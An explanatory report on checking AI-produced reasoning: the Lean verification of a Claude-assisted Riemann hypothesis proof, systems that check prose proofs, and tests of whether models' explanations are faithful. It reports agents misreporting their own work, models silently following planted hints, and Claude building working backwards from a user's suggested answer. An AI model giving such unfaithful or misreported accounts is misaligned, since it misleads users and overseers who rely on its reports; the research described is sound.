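That line is correct only if the definition of the zeta function behind it is correct. On part of the plane, the function equals the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. Elsewhere the sum doesn't converge, and mathematicians extend the function by other means. Lean, however, assigns the value 0 to an infinite sum that doesn't converge. If someone defined the zeta function by the sum alone, it would be 0 at *s* = ⅓, and Lean would accept a short proof that the Riemann hypothesis is false.

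Mathlib uses the properly extended function. The journal article *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described how the function was formalized and how the hypothesis was formally stated sixteen months before Alpöge's announcement, so nobody could have shaped the statement to suit his proof.

### Who has checked the Riemann proof

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his checks on the day of the announcement. The table shows the main results from *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

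| Check | Result | Problem it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | No errors | A step that fails |
| List the axioms | The five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms | A "sorry" or a hidden assumption |
| Compare the Mathlib files with the official copies | All 8,322 are identical | An altered definition, such as a false zeta function |
| Compare the theorems with a separate file of statements that imports only Mathlib | All five match | A theorem with the right name but the wrong content |
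| Run independent kernels on the exported proof | Two accept it, one in 28 minutes and the other in just over 3 | A bug in Lean's kernel, or hostile code in the files |

A third checker, lean4lean, stopped on five files because they exceeded its step limit, then accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of two other checkers couldn't process the proof because they didn't support one type of definition in it. A checker that fails to process a correct proof is incomplete, but its failure isn't evidence of an error in the proof.

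Sutherland ran his checks with Anthropic's Claude Code, so a Claude agent helped to test a Claude proof. Philipp found that agents had misreported their own work, which is a reason to want other people's results as well. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof are correct. It reports that dozens of people had compiled the library and obtained the same export file, and that several kernels in different programming languages had accepted that file. Two of the kernels come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound.

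The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which develop Lean and its library, endorsed the certification. Both have an interest in Lean's reputation, and Renaissance Philanthropy says that both receive money from the founder of the trading firm XTX Markets to advance the use of AI in mathematics. Readers don't have to rely on the endorsement, because anyone with Sutherland's files and a computer with about 50 gigabytes of memory can repeat the fastest independent check.

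Newspapers have given conflicting accounts. A Hindustan Times article that quotes posts from 23 and 24 November says nobody outside the two teams had reported confirming that either the Riemann proof or a new Navier–Stokes proof addresses the real problem. That was already out of date for the Riemann proof. The same newspaper's *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* correctly reports the certification.

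The statement holds for the Navier–Stokes proof. On the same day as the Riemann announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can blow up with no outside force, the case OpenAI had left open. A key step depends on a file of numerical data that they hadn't released, so outsiders couldn't fully check it.

A few details of the Riemann check also remained open. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), Sutherland's run of Lean's official kernel on the complete export was still unfinished on 22 November, although that kernel had accepted every file separately. But the joint statement lists the official kernel among those that had accepted the export. The certification names only the classical Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's library also proves a generalised version for a family called Dirichlet L-functions, and the same programs accepted that proof. It doesn't cover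 the wider families that mathematicians often include under the name "generalised Riemann hypothesis".

Under the Clay institute's own rules, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reported that the problem was still marked "Unsolved" on the institute's website on 22 November. In early December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the institute hadn't decided whether to give Alpöge the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules predated AI. The institute's hesitation concerns credit and acceptance, and nobody has reported an error in the proof.

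### Proofs that outsiders can't see

OpenAI has withheld a 1,147-page proof on another Millennium problem, which concerns the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics. Alpöge's library is far longer and harder to read, but anyone can check it by running a kernel. Outsiders can't check the Yang–Mills proof at all until OpenAI releases it, and its length isn't evidence for or against its correctness. Anyone who believes it now relies on OpenAI's word and its success with Navier–Stokes, much as the Martians in Tymoczko's story relied on Simon.

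Readers can't check a claimed Lean proof without its files. In January 2026, Freeman asked other Lean users where to follow the discussion of a supposed Lean proof that the Navier–Stokes equations are well behaved. One replied that most of the discussion was on Twitter and that the promised file hadn't appeared (Freeman, 2026, *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes*).

### Whether a proof that nobody understands is an explanation

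A readable proof convinces people that a theorem is true by showing them why. Alpöge's library convinces them without showing them why. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things". Mathematicians disagree about how much it is worth to know that a theorem is true without understanding why.

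Those who think a formal check is worth little point out that hardly anyone doubted the Riemann hypothesis. "We really wanted to know why it was true," Maynard told the *New York Times*, although he was at least 98 per cent certain that Alpöge's proof was correct. Mathematicians had hoped that a proof would bring ideas they could use on other problems. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile told *Scientific American* that a correct proof would be "something like a Rosetta Stone" linking branches of mathematics, provided that people understood it. Checking the proof with a kernel doesn't show whether the same method would work for the wider families of L-functions, but someone who knew why the proof works might be able to tell.

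Brian Conrad of Stanford went further and called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Part of the concern is that if the credit goes to whoever first gets a file accepted by the kernel, other people have to turn 17 million lines of code into readable mathematics for much less reward. Alpöge says he intends to write the argument up properly, and has admitted that the code is "full of garbage" and that he should have cleaned it up first. He also described a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages, but he later apologised for a joke about that figure, so it is a poor guide to how much work the write-up will take.

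Calegari defends the release, borrowing the mathematician Daniel Litt's image of a library that contains every possible book. In this image, Alpöge found the book containing the proof and took it off the shelf, without claiming to have written it in the usual sense. People trying to understand the hypothesis can now start from a proof they know to be correct. The proof is also immediately useful, because many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those that need only the versions Alpöge proved no longer depend on an unproved assumption.

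Understanding can also come after a formal check has begun. In 2020, Peter Scholze, a Fields Medal winner, asked Lean users to check one of his proofs because hardly anyone else knew the subject well enough. A team led by Johan Commelin confirmed it with minor corrections. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, using Lean as a guide. Scholze compared the proof to a thick jungle that the software had helped people through.

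The comparison has limits, because Scholze understood his own argument in outline and could answer questions about it, while nobody can yet do that for all of Alpöge's. The Lean files do at least record what each result depends on, and Lean users already map these dependencies. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a map for the prime number theorem that volunteers used to divide up the formalisation work. A similar map of the Riemann library could show which parts the main theorem needs. Within two days of the announcement, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had posted a draft explaining some of the methods.

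The Lean library is a better explanation than almost any readable proof for someone who only wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, because readers can overlook a mistake, as they did in Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem. But the library hardly explains why the hypothesis is true. Both sides can accept this. They disagree about whether mathematicians should publish a formal proof before they have one that explains why the result is true.

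A person who understands a proof can also notice that it proves the wrong thing, which is the one problem the kernel can't detect. For example, a reader who sees that the proof of *n* − (*n* + 1) = 0 works because subtraction stops at zero will realise that the theorem isn't about ordinary subtraction. The Riemann proof hardly needs this protection, because its statement is one line long and experts had examined it before the proof existed. But experts won't have examined definitions that an AI system wrote specifically for a theorem, and an argument that people can follow may expose a bad one.

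## Checking reasoning written in ordinary language

Most AI explanations are ordinary prose, which no proof kernel can check. Suppose a user asks which numbers satisfy *x*² = *x*, and the system replies, "Divide both sides by *x*. This gives *x* = 1." Both sentences sound like school algebra, but the answer leaves out 0, which also satisfies the equation. Dividing by *x* is valid only if *x* isn't 0, and the explanation omits that condition.

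A *hidden premise* is a condition that an argument needs but doesn't state. Readers often miss one because they check only whether each sentence sounds right. To find it, they have to ask what changed at each step and what permits the change. Here, "*x*² = *x*" became "*x* = 1" by dividing both sides by *x*, which is allowed only if *x* isn't 0. Nothing in the question rules out 0, so the step fails.

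A sound argument avoids the division. Subtracting *x* from both sides gives *x*² − *x* = 0, or *x*(*x* − 1) = 0. A product is 0 only if one of its factors is 0, so *x* is either 0 or 1.

### Accounting for every change

*Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) describes a system that applies this question at every step. One language model, the solver, answers the problem and can search the web. Another, the formaliser, rewrites the solution as a series of *states*. Each state lists what the argument has established so far and has a slot for the answer, which begins as "ANSWER = ?".

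The formaliser must justify each move to a new state in one of three ways. A citation names a theorem, definition or law, which must exist and apply to the current state. A computation covers arithmetic, algebra and other mechanical operations. The third justification, "problem given", covers only facts that the question states directly. The formaliser must use citation or computation to derive anything the question only implies.

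The central rule is that the justification must cover the whole change. Every member of Δ, the set of differences between two states, must also be in *L*, the set of changes that the justification permits. A new claim therefore fails if the justification does not permit it, even if the claim is true. In the example, division permits the change to *x* = 1 only if an earlier state contains "*x* ≠ 0". The formaliser could add that line as a separate step, but no theorem, computation or statement in the question would justify it.

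The starting state needs its own check because there is no earlier state to compare it with. Without this check, the formaliser could write "*x* is a nonzero number" at the top. A separate judge compares each line of the starting state with the question and confirms that the answer slot is still empty.

The judges are also language models, and each one checks a particular kind of justification. They are warned that language models invent things and told to look for errors. Because such judges can object to trivial flaws, a filter can overrule a rejection, but only if every objection is cosmetic. Another component can add a standard convention of the field, provided that the convention has a published source and the addition is recorded. If a serious objection remains, the system tries a limited number of repairs, then either certifies the answer or declines it.

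Saldivar and Slivinski argue that this format exposes every hidden premise. Either the premise appears in a state without a justification, or it is missing and the record fails to account for the change. But this guarantee depends on the judge making no mistakes. If the formaliser leaves out "*x* ≠ 0", the judge still has to know that dividing by *x* requires it.

Saldivar and Slivinski therefore separate two ways to miss an error. The record may not expose it, or the judge may overlook an error the record does expose. Suppose prose leaves 30 per cent of errors unexposed and the judge overlooks 10 per cent of the rest. The share of errors missed is then 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.37. If rewriting reduces the unexposed share to 5 per cent, the share missed falls to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.145. Changing the format can thus improve the check even if the judge gets no better at spotting exposed errors.

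### Where Theoria helps

To test this, Saldivar and Slivinski used 95 machine-written proofs from 15 subjects, each with one planted error. They compared Theoria's step-by-step judges with a single judge that read the whole proof. Both used GPT-5.5 with web search.

| Planted error | Proofs | Theoria caught | Whole-argument judge caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 32 | 29 (90.6%) | 20 (62.5%) |
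| Invented citation | 20 | 20 (100%) | 18 (90%) |
| Arithmetic error | 20 | 19 (95%) | 19 (95%) |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 (100%) | 9 (100%) |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 (92.9%) | 13 (92.9%) |
| All | 95 | 90 (94.7%) | 79 (83.2%) |

The pattern supports their argument. A wrong sum is as visible in prose as in a list of states, so rewriting shouldn't help the judge find it, and it didn't. Nearly all of Theoria's advantage came from hidden premises. Its advantage on invented citations was only two proofs.

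A judge that rejects nearly everything will catch most errors, so the rate of false alarms matters too. The test included 15 correct proofs, but Saldivar and Slivinski don't report how many each method rejected. In a smaller test with 24 handmade faulty proofs and six correct ones, neither method ended up rejecting a correct proof.

Theoria's advantage disappeared on real answers. Saldivar and Slivinski ran it on 185 problems from a rechecked version of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. It certified 105 answers, of which 96 (91.4 per cent) matched the answer key. The solver was right on 83.8 per cent of all 185 problems, so the error rate among certified answers was about half the overall rate. But when Claude Opus simply rated its confidence in each answer, 97 of its top 105 were right, and a GPT-based judge got 98.

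Saldivar and Slivinski also ran the Opus judge without setting how many answers it should certify. It certified 148, of which 134 were right. That was 38 more right answers and 5 more wrong ones than Theoria certified. Which result is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

Theoria and the Opus judge made different mistakes, with only two errors in common among their top 105 answers. Requiring both methods to accept an answer left 77 answers, of which 74 (96.1 per cent) were right. Unlike a confidence score, Theoria's record also shows a person which step to examine.

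A declined answer isn't necessarily wrong. The solver had answered 58 of the 80 declined problems correctly, an error rate of 27.5 per cent. Saldivar and Slivinski also give error rates of 42.5 and 26.6 per cent for declined answers in other comparisons, so it is unclear how likely a declined answer is to be wrong. Theoria declines some answers because their arguments are hard to put into this format. In a second test, on graduate-level science questions, it certified only 7 of 22 organic chemistry answers.

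The work is a preprint by two independent researchers who tested their own system, and language models did both the judging and the grading. The model graders rated all nine certified answers that differed from the key defensible, which would raise the score to 100 per cent. But when four AI judges later reviewed those nine, their verdicts supported the key on one and Theoria on two and left six unresolved, so the 91.4 per cent figure is safer.

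### Using programs for some of the steps

*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) translates an explanation into a small formal language so that a program can check parts of it. For example, the line "compute *x* = 2 × 15" becomes an instruction, and the program runs it and compares the output with the claimed result. The program also checks that each step uses only facts from earlier steps, and tests conditions such as "the robot never enters square (2, 3)". A language model judges the steps that the program can't run.

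The translation could hide an error. If a solution breaks one of the question's conditions, a model that reads both might leave out that condition so that the solution makes sense. VeryTrace therefore has one model extract the facts and conditions from the question before another model translates the solution.

VeryTrace sends any errors it finds back to the solver, which can revise its answer up to five times. This raised one model's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 83.3 to 90.0 per cent, a gain of only two problems out of 30. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the program's checks with a language model's, the score fell back to 83.3. The program was much less useful for puzzles about family relationships, where it could carry out only 2.8 per cent of the checks on calculation steps.

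Those scores measure how well the whole system solves problems. When used to check other solutions to school word problems, VeryTrace accepted 9.7 per cent of the wrong ones and rejected 11.4 per cent of the right ones. Its check is therefore neither sound nor complete, even though part of it is mechanical.

*ProofSketcher* (Kommuru, Khanvilkar and Parekh, 2026) leaves less to a model's judgment. A language model writes only an outline of a proof, and a small trusted program turns each part of the outline into exact claims that need proof. For example, an outline might try to prove that *x*² = *x* implies *x* = 1 by treating *x* = 0 and *x* ≠ 0 as separate cases. The program would then require a proof of *x* = 1 in each case. No such proof exists when *x* is 0, so the outline fails in that case and the model has to revise it.

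ProofSketcher can prove a claim with its own rules or call an outside solver, which must supply a certificate. Kommuru and colleagues report that it proved 92.2 per cent of the theorems in miniF2F, a standard test set, compared with 88.9 per cent for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. However, it starts from a theorem already written in formal language, so someone with a prose question must first translate it and check that the formal statement matches the question.

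A prose format can have some of this structure without a formal language. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model split a proof into short modules, each with its premises, conclusion and argument. A model then checks each module separately, assuming the modules it relies on are correct. In one olympiad proof, an earlier result was that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later module used this result as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first claim but not the second, and the checker caught the error.

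Barkallah and colleagues compared this modular method with a model that judged the whole proof. On competition problems, both found around 90 per cent of the faulty steps, but the modular method raised fewer false alarms. It also found more of the errors in 100 research papers that their authors had later corrected. The method may help more with long proofs because the checker never has to consider the whole argument at once.

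### Running the explanation without the question

*TRUE* (Yang, 2026) checks whether an explanation contains everything needed to reach the answer. The explanation must set out the steps without revealing the answer or any intermediate results. A second model then carries out those steps without seeing the question, using tools such as a calculator. If it reaches the correct answer, Yang calls the explanation trustworthy.

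When the first model had answered correctly, the second model recovered 98.1 per cent of the answers to school word problems and 95.4 per cent of those to harder mathematics problems. On HotpotQA, where questions combine facts from several articles, it recovered only 38.5 per cent. An explanation such as "find the director's birthplace" is a clear instruction, but a reader needs another source to carry it out.

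A model can give a right answer with steps that don't lead to it, and how often this happens can depend on how the model is told to explain itself. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, telling a model to make a plan and then follow it produced about as many right answers as ordinary step-by-step reasoning. But for 54.3 per cent of the right answers reached with a plan, the second model couldn't recover the answer from the explanation, compared with 4.2 per cent for ordinary reasoning.

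Yang's test can't verify a new answer because it compares the result with a known correct one. A user could compare it with the system's own answer instead, but a match would show only that the steps lead to that answer. A second model told to divide *x*² = *x* by *x* would also get 1 and miss the solution 0. The test is more useful for finding missing steps than bad ones.

### Language models as graders of proofs

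Earlier researchers trained models to grade reasoning. In *process supervision*, a model learns to score each step of a solution, often from examples people have marked right or wrong. Outcome supervision uses only the final answer, so it can reward a solution that reaches the right answer through a bad step. Saldivar and Slivinski credit Lightman and colleagues with showing in 2023 that process supervision works better for mathematics.

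These step scorers did worse on harder material. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested them on leading models' answers to recent competition problems, with every step labelled by hand. One of the best step scorers scored 78.3 on an older benchmark but only 37.3 on this one. Readers also can't learn from a score which premise a step used or why the step might be wrong.

A *prover–verifier game*, which Kirchner and colleagues applied to language models in 2024, trains a strong model, the prover, to write solutions and a weaker one, the verifier, to judge them. In some rounds the prover earns a reward when the verifier accepts a correct solution, and in others when it accepts a wrong one. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, while the prover learns to write correct solutions that are easier to follow. But a solution that convinces the verifier can still be wrong.

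By 2026, general-purpose models could grade many written proofs without special training. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave three inexpensive models 1,000 olympiad-style proofs, along with a correct proof for each problem. Each model agreed with human pass-or-fail decisions on 80 to 87 per cent of the proofs. Rejecting every proof would have matched 66 per cent of the human decisions.

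Agreement rose to 88 per cent when Grayzel accepted a proof only if all three models passed it, but Grayzel states that "agreement is not verification". The rule passed about 310 proofs, of which human graders had failed roughly 45, or one in seven. It also rejected about 76 proofs that the graders had passed.

Models differ more on harder proofs. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 AI-written proofs of university-level problems for *AdvancedMathBench* and had experts mark them. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4 per cent of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9 per cent of the invalid ones. At its highest setting, GPT-5.5 accepted 78.9 per cent of the valid proofs and rejected 73.3 per cent of the invalid ones.

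If half of a batch of such proofs were invalid, about 39 per cent of the proofs Claude Opus 4.8 accepted would be invalid, compared with 25 per cent for GPT-5.5. Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which a model had given inconsistent verdicts, so the error rates should be lower for ordinary proofs.

Sometimes the models rejected an invalid proof for the wrong reason. Kong and colleagues compared each model's explanation with the experts' notes, using another language model that agreed with human reviewers 96.7 per cent of the time. By this stricter standard, GPT-5.5's success on invalid proofs fell from 73.3 to 55.1 per cent, so about a quarter of its correct rejections came with faulty or incomplete reasons. A person who used those reasons to repair the proof could change the wrong step.

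Access to a correct solution makes grading easier. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to the 2025 US olympiad and had experts and models mark them out of 7. They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences in marks more heavily. Two experts agreed with each other at 0.76. All fourteen models scored below 0.70 even with a correct solution and a marking scheme, and the best reached only 0.53 without them. The set contained only 48 solutions. The 0.53 result is closer to what a user with a new question could expect, since they have no correct solution to supply.

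Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) found in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* that the wording of the instructions also affected the results for every model they tested. Smaller models were at most about 10 per cent less accurate than the leading ones but up to about 25 per cent less consistent. It therefore makes sense to run a smaller model several times and read the proof if the verdicts conflict.

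Some disagreements are about the standard of proof rather than the mathematics. *QEDBENCH* (2026) uses one marking scheme for undergraduate courses and another that allows steps a specialist would find trivial. A checker has to choose a standard before deciding whether a missing step is an error.

### Misread questions and shifting words

An answer can pass a check of every step and still answer the wrong question. Suppose a user asks how many guest lists of at most two people can be drawn from five friends. There is one empty list, five lists with one friend and ten with two, so the answer is 16. A system that reads "at most" as "at least" will subtract the six lists with fewer than two friends from all 32 and get 26. Its arithmetic is correct, and each step follows from the one before.

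Saldivar and Slivinski acknowledge that their system can miss this kind of error. The judge of the starting state may catch it, but that judge can also misread the question. VeryTrace's separate reading of the question keeps the solution from influencing the translator, but the translator can still make its own mistake. A person can reduce the risk by restating the question before reading the answer and by trying the question on a small case. With only one friend, the possible lists are an empty list and a list with that friend. Both contain at most two people and neither contains at least two, so the difference is obvious.

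A word can also change meaning during an argument. Suppose a lease lets the landlord end a tenancy after three late payments in a year, and defines "year" as a calendar year. The tenant paid late in November, January and March. An AI system says these three payments fell within a year, cites the clause, and concludes that the landlord can end the tenancy. The dates do fall within twelve months, and the clause does mention three late payments in a year, but only two of the payments fell in the same calendar year.

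A judge that checks each step separately may accept both steps, because they use the same word even though its meaning has changed. The checker can catch the error by replacing the key word with its definition everywhere it appears. The argument then includes the claim that three late payments fell in one calendar year, which the dates disprove.

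## Finding out whether the explanation describes what the system did

Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the one when it added 36 and 59 appears to be false. In 2025, Anthropic traced the answer to two groups of components inside the model. One responds to "something near 36 plus something near 60" and favours answers near 92. The other responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and favours answers ending in 5. Together they produce 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

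The mismatch probably arose because the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, whereas its ability to add came from training that adjusted its weights in whatever way produced correct sums.

Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude's written steps are the ones it took or a plausible argument for a conclusion it had already reached. Looking inside a network is slow and requires access to the weights, so most tests of faithfulness use only the model's inputs and outputs.

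### Planting a hint

In the best-known test, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation would mention it. Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Turpin's team found that models followed cues such as an expert's supposed opinion without mentioning them in their explanations.

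Newer models often write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. In 2025, Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test whether the chain of thought mentions a hint that changed the answer. Young reports that it did so in about 25 per cent of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1. When further training made models exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models without this kind of reasoning mention planted cues significantly less often than models with it.

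Young ran a similar experiment on 12 models with downloadable weights, some from early 2026. Hints added to the text changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it also depended on the hint.

| Hint, pointing to a wrong option | Answers it changed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
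|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question give this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The two hints that went unmentioned most often are also the ones a user is most likely to give by accident. Someone who writes "I think it's B, but please check" may get an argument for B that never refers to the suggestion. The user can easily check whether the suggestion affected the answer by asking again in a new conversation without it.

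The percentages depend a good deal on how researchers measure them. Young's figure for DeepSeek R1 is 74.8 per cent, almost twice Anthropic's, perhaps because the hints were more explicit, the model had changed, or the judge counted more things as an acknowledgement. A second way of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave 82.6 per cent instead of 69.7. Some explanations that omit the hint may also be accurate, because a model that changes its answer for another reason will sometimes choose the hinted option by chance. Young's rate doesn't correct for this.

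The difference between the reasoning and the final answer was bigger. In a rough keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 per cent. Young suggests that models suppress the information, though a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

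A model that mentions one hint may still leave out another. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) also object in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that the test works only on models that are misled by hints, which happens less with better models. Newer Claude models follow wrong hints less often, but they still follow some. For many of the newest models, the companies release only a summary of the reasoning, so an outside tester can't tell whether the hint was missing from the reasoning or only from the summary.

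### Changing an input that the explanation relies on

Anyone who can ask the model a second question can test its explanation by changing details of the case. If a model predicts heart disease and gives the patient's age as the decisive reason, a large enough change in age should change the prediction, while changing a detail that the explanation treats as irrelevant should not.

Mayne and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 this way with a dilemma about a car that would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on. It explained that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men. The stated principle requires going straight on in both cases, so something else, apparently the victims' sex, affected the choice. Models don't always give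 the same answer twice, so a single reversal could be chance, and a careful tester asks each version several times.

To measure this on a larger scale, Mayne and colleagues had five other language models predict how a model would answer a second case that differed from the first in at most two details. The predictors knew the model's first answer, and predicted once without the model's explanation of it and once with it. The gain was the share of prediction errors that the explanation removed. For example, if accuracy rose from 70 to 79 per cent, the explanation removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30 per cent. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, on subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas, the gain was between 11 and 37 per cent.

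The explanations helped predict what the models would do next, but the gain was only 6 per cent for moral dilemmas, compared with 43 per cent for diabetes. In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. The models' inconsistency accounts for part of the shortfall. Even someone who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have achieved a gain of only 78 per cent, compared with 36 per cent from reading its explanations.

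Predictions by software may not show how much a person would learn from the explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used human predictors as well as language models, and Mayne and colleagues also describe its results as positive.

An explanation can predict a system's answers well and still be false. For example, the explanation that Claude carries the one correctly predicts its answer to 47 + 38, even if Claude adds the numbers another way.

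### Altering the written reasoning

A model may need its chain of thought to reach the answer, or it may reach the answer directly from the question, without relying on the reasoning it writes. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats the direct route as a shortcut, and counts an explanation as faithful only if the information that determines the answer passes through the written reasoning.

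A researcher can look for a shortcut by putting an error into the model's written reasoning, such as changing "6 + 9 = 15" to "6 + 9 = 16", and having the model continue from there. If the answer changes from 95 to 96, the written sum affected it. If the answer is still 95, the model may not have used the written sum, or it may have corrected the mistake without mentioning it. Lanham and colleagues ran experiments like this on Claude models in 2023, and according to Young, the effect varied substantially between tasks.

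In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measure the effect of a reasoning step without inserting errors. They give the model its own reasoning up to but not including the step, have it finish 50 times, and count how often it reaches its original answer. They then repeat this with the step included. The difference between the two rates is the step's importance.

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and would check again. This remark had no effect on how often it reached its answer. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the rate rose from about 52 to 94 per cent because this step uncovered a wrong sign. A reader would have had little reason to treat the two remarks differently. Du and colleagues also asked language models to pick out the important steps, and the models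 did poorly compared with what the data allowed. Training them for the task helped considerably when the final answer was wrong, but much less when it was right.

A step may still be needed even if removing it has no measured effect. If every way of finishing a problem includes the same multiplication, the model will do that multiplication even after the researcher removes it, and the rate won't change. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion weights, and nearly all the problems were mathematical.

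Du and colleagues found that when the smallest model gave a wrong answer, the step that most often had a large effect was the one stating the final answer. This suggests that the model often made up the answer at the end instead of building towards it. Readers should therefore check that the last line of an explanation follows from the one before.

### Measuring inside the network

Internal measurements can show how a model reached its answer even when its explanation and behaviour look normal. In the addition study, Anthropic's researchers divided the network's activity into components that respond to recognisable things, then traced which ones contributed to the answer. To test the trace, they altered a component and checked whether the output changed as expected. In one text, the model used the component for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" to work out the year 1995. When the researchers replaced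 this component with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model produced 1998.

The same method exposed an explanation that Claude had worked out backwards from a user's answer. The user asked for help with a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and said they had worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Claude couldn't calculate that cosine directly. Its written working gave the cosine as 0.8, and the trace showed that Claude got this figure by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the working changed to match. In a similar problem that required the square root of 0.64, which Claude could calculate, it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

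A calculator gives about 0.755 for the cosine (in radians), so a reader who checked that one line would have rejected the working without seeing inside the network. The trace also shows why the error occurred, which gives readers reason to suspect similar errors on other questions where the user suggests an answer.

The researchers chose examples where they had a clear idea of what they might find. Their tools also miss part of the computation, so a step that doesn't appear in the trace may still have taken place. Fuller accounts exist mainly for small networks that do a single task.

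### Whether faithfulness matters

Fok and Weld think faithfulness hardly matters for judging a single answer, and some experiments support this view. In studies they cite, people made no better decisions with models simple enough to understand directly than with models that other software had explained approximately. But Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people debug a system or predict whether it will work on new cases.

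Those exceptions cover much of what people want from an explanation. A doctor who reads that a patient's age decided one prediction will expect similar predictions for other patients of that age. If the explanation is unfaithful, that expectation may be wrong. When the reader can't check the answer at all, the explanation is useful only as evidence that the system reached the answer sensibly, and an unfaithful explanation doesn't provide that evidence.

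Faithfulness can matter for a single answer too, if the check is incomplete. A reader can confirm every step of a prose argument and still miss evidence that it leaves out. If the system built the argument backwards from the user's suggestion, it is more likely to have left out evidence against that suggestion. Fok and Weld's argument therefore works best for answers that the reader can check fully, such as a route through a maze.

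In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) doubts that a model can describe its own workings. When a user asks for an explanation, the model runs again and generates more text. To report how it produced the answer, it would need information about the training data, weights or intermediate values involved. Sarkar argues that a model that can't draw on this information can't reflect it in an explanation, even if the user asks for the answer and explanation together.

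Sarkar calls a language model's explanations of its own answers "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they appear to describe. The danger is that people mistake them for real accounts of that process. Before the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* were sanctioned, one of them asked ChatGPT whether a case it had invented was real. ChatGPT replied that the case was real and could be found in legal databases.

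Sarkar's argument depends on the assumption that the model has no access to the relevant information, which is too strong. A model uses the same weights to explain its answer as it used to produce it, and while writing the explanation it can draw on intermediate values from earlier in the conversation. The argument is weaker still for reasoning written before the answer, because the model uses that text when it answers. In Du and colleagues' geometry problem, a single remark nearly doubled the chance of reaching the final answer.

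The addition example shows that a model can have access to such information and still describe its method wrongly. The best evidence that models sometimes use this information comes from Mayne and colleagues, who replaced each model's explanations with those of models from other families that had given the same answers. If a model has no special knowledge of itself, its own explanations should predict its behaviour no better than another model's explanations do. In all five families, the model's own explanations predicted its behaviour better, with a gain 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, even when the other model was stronger.

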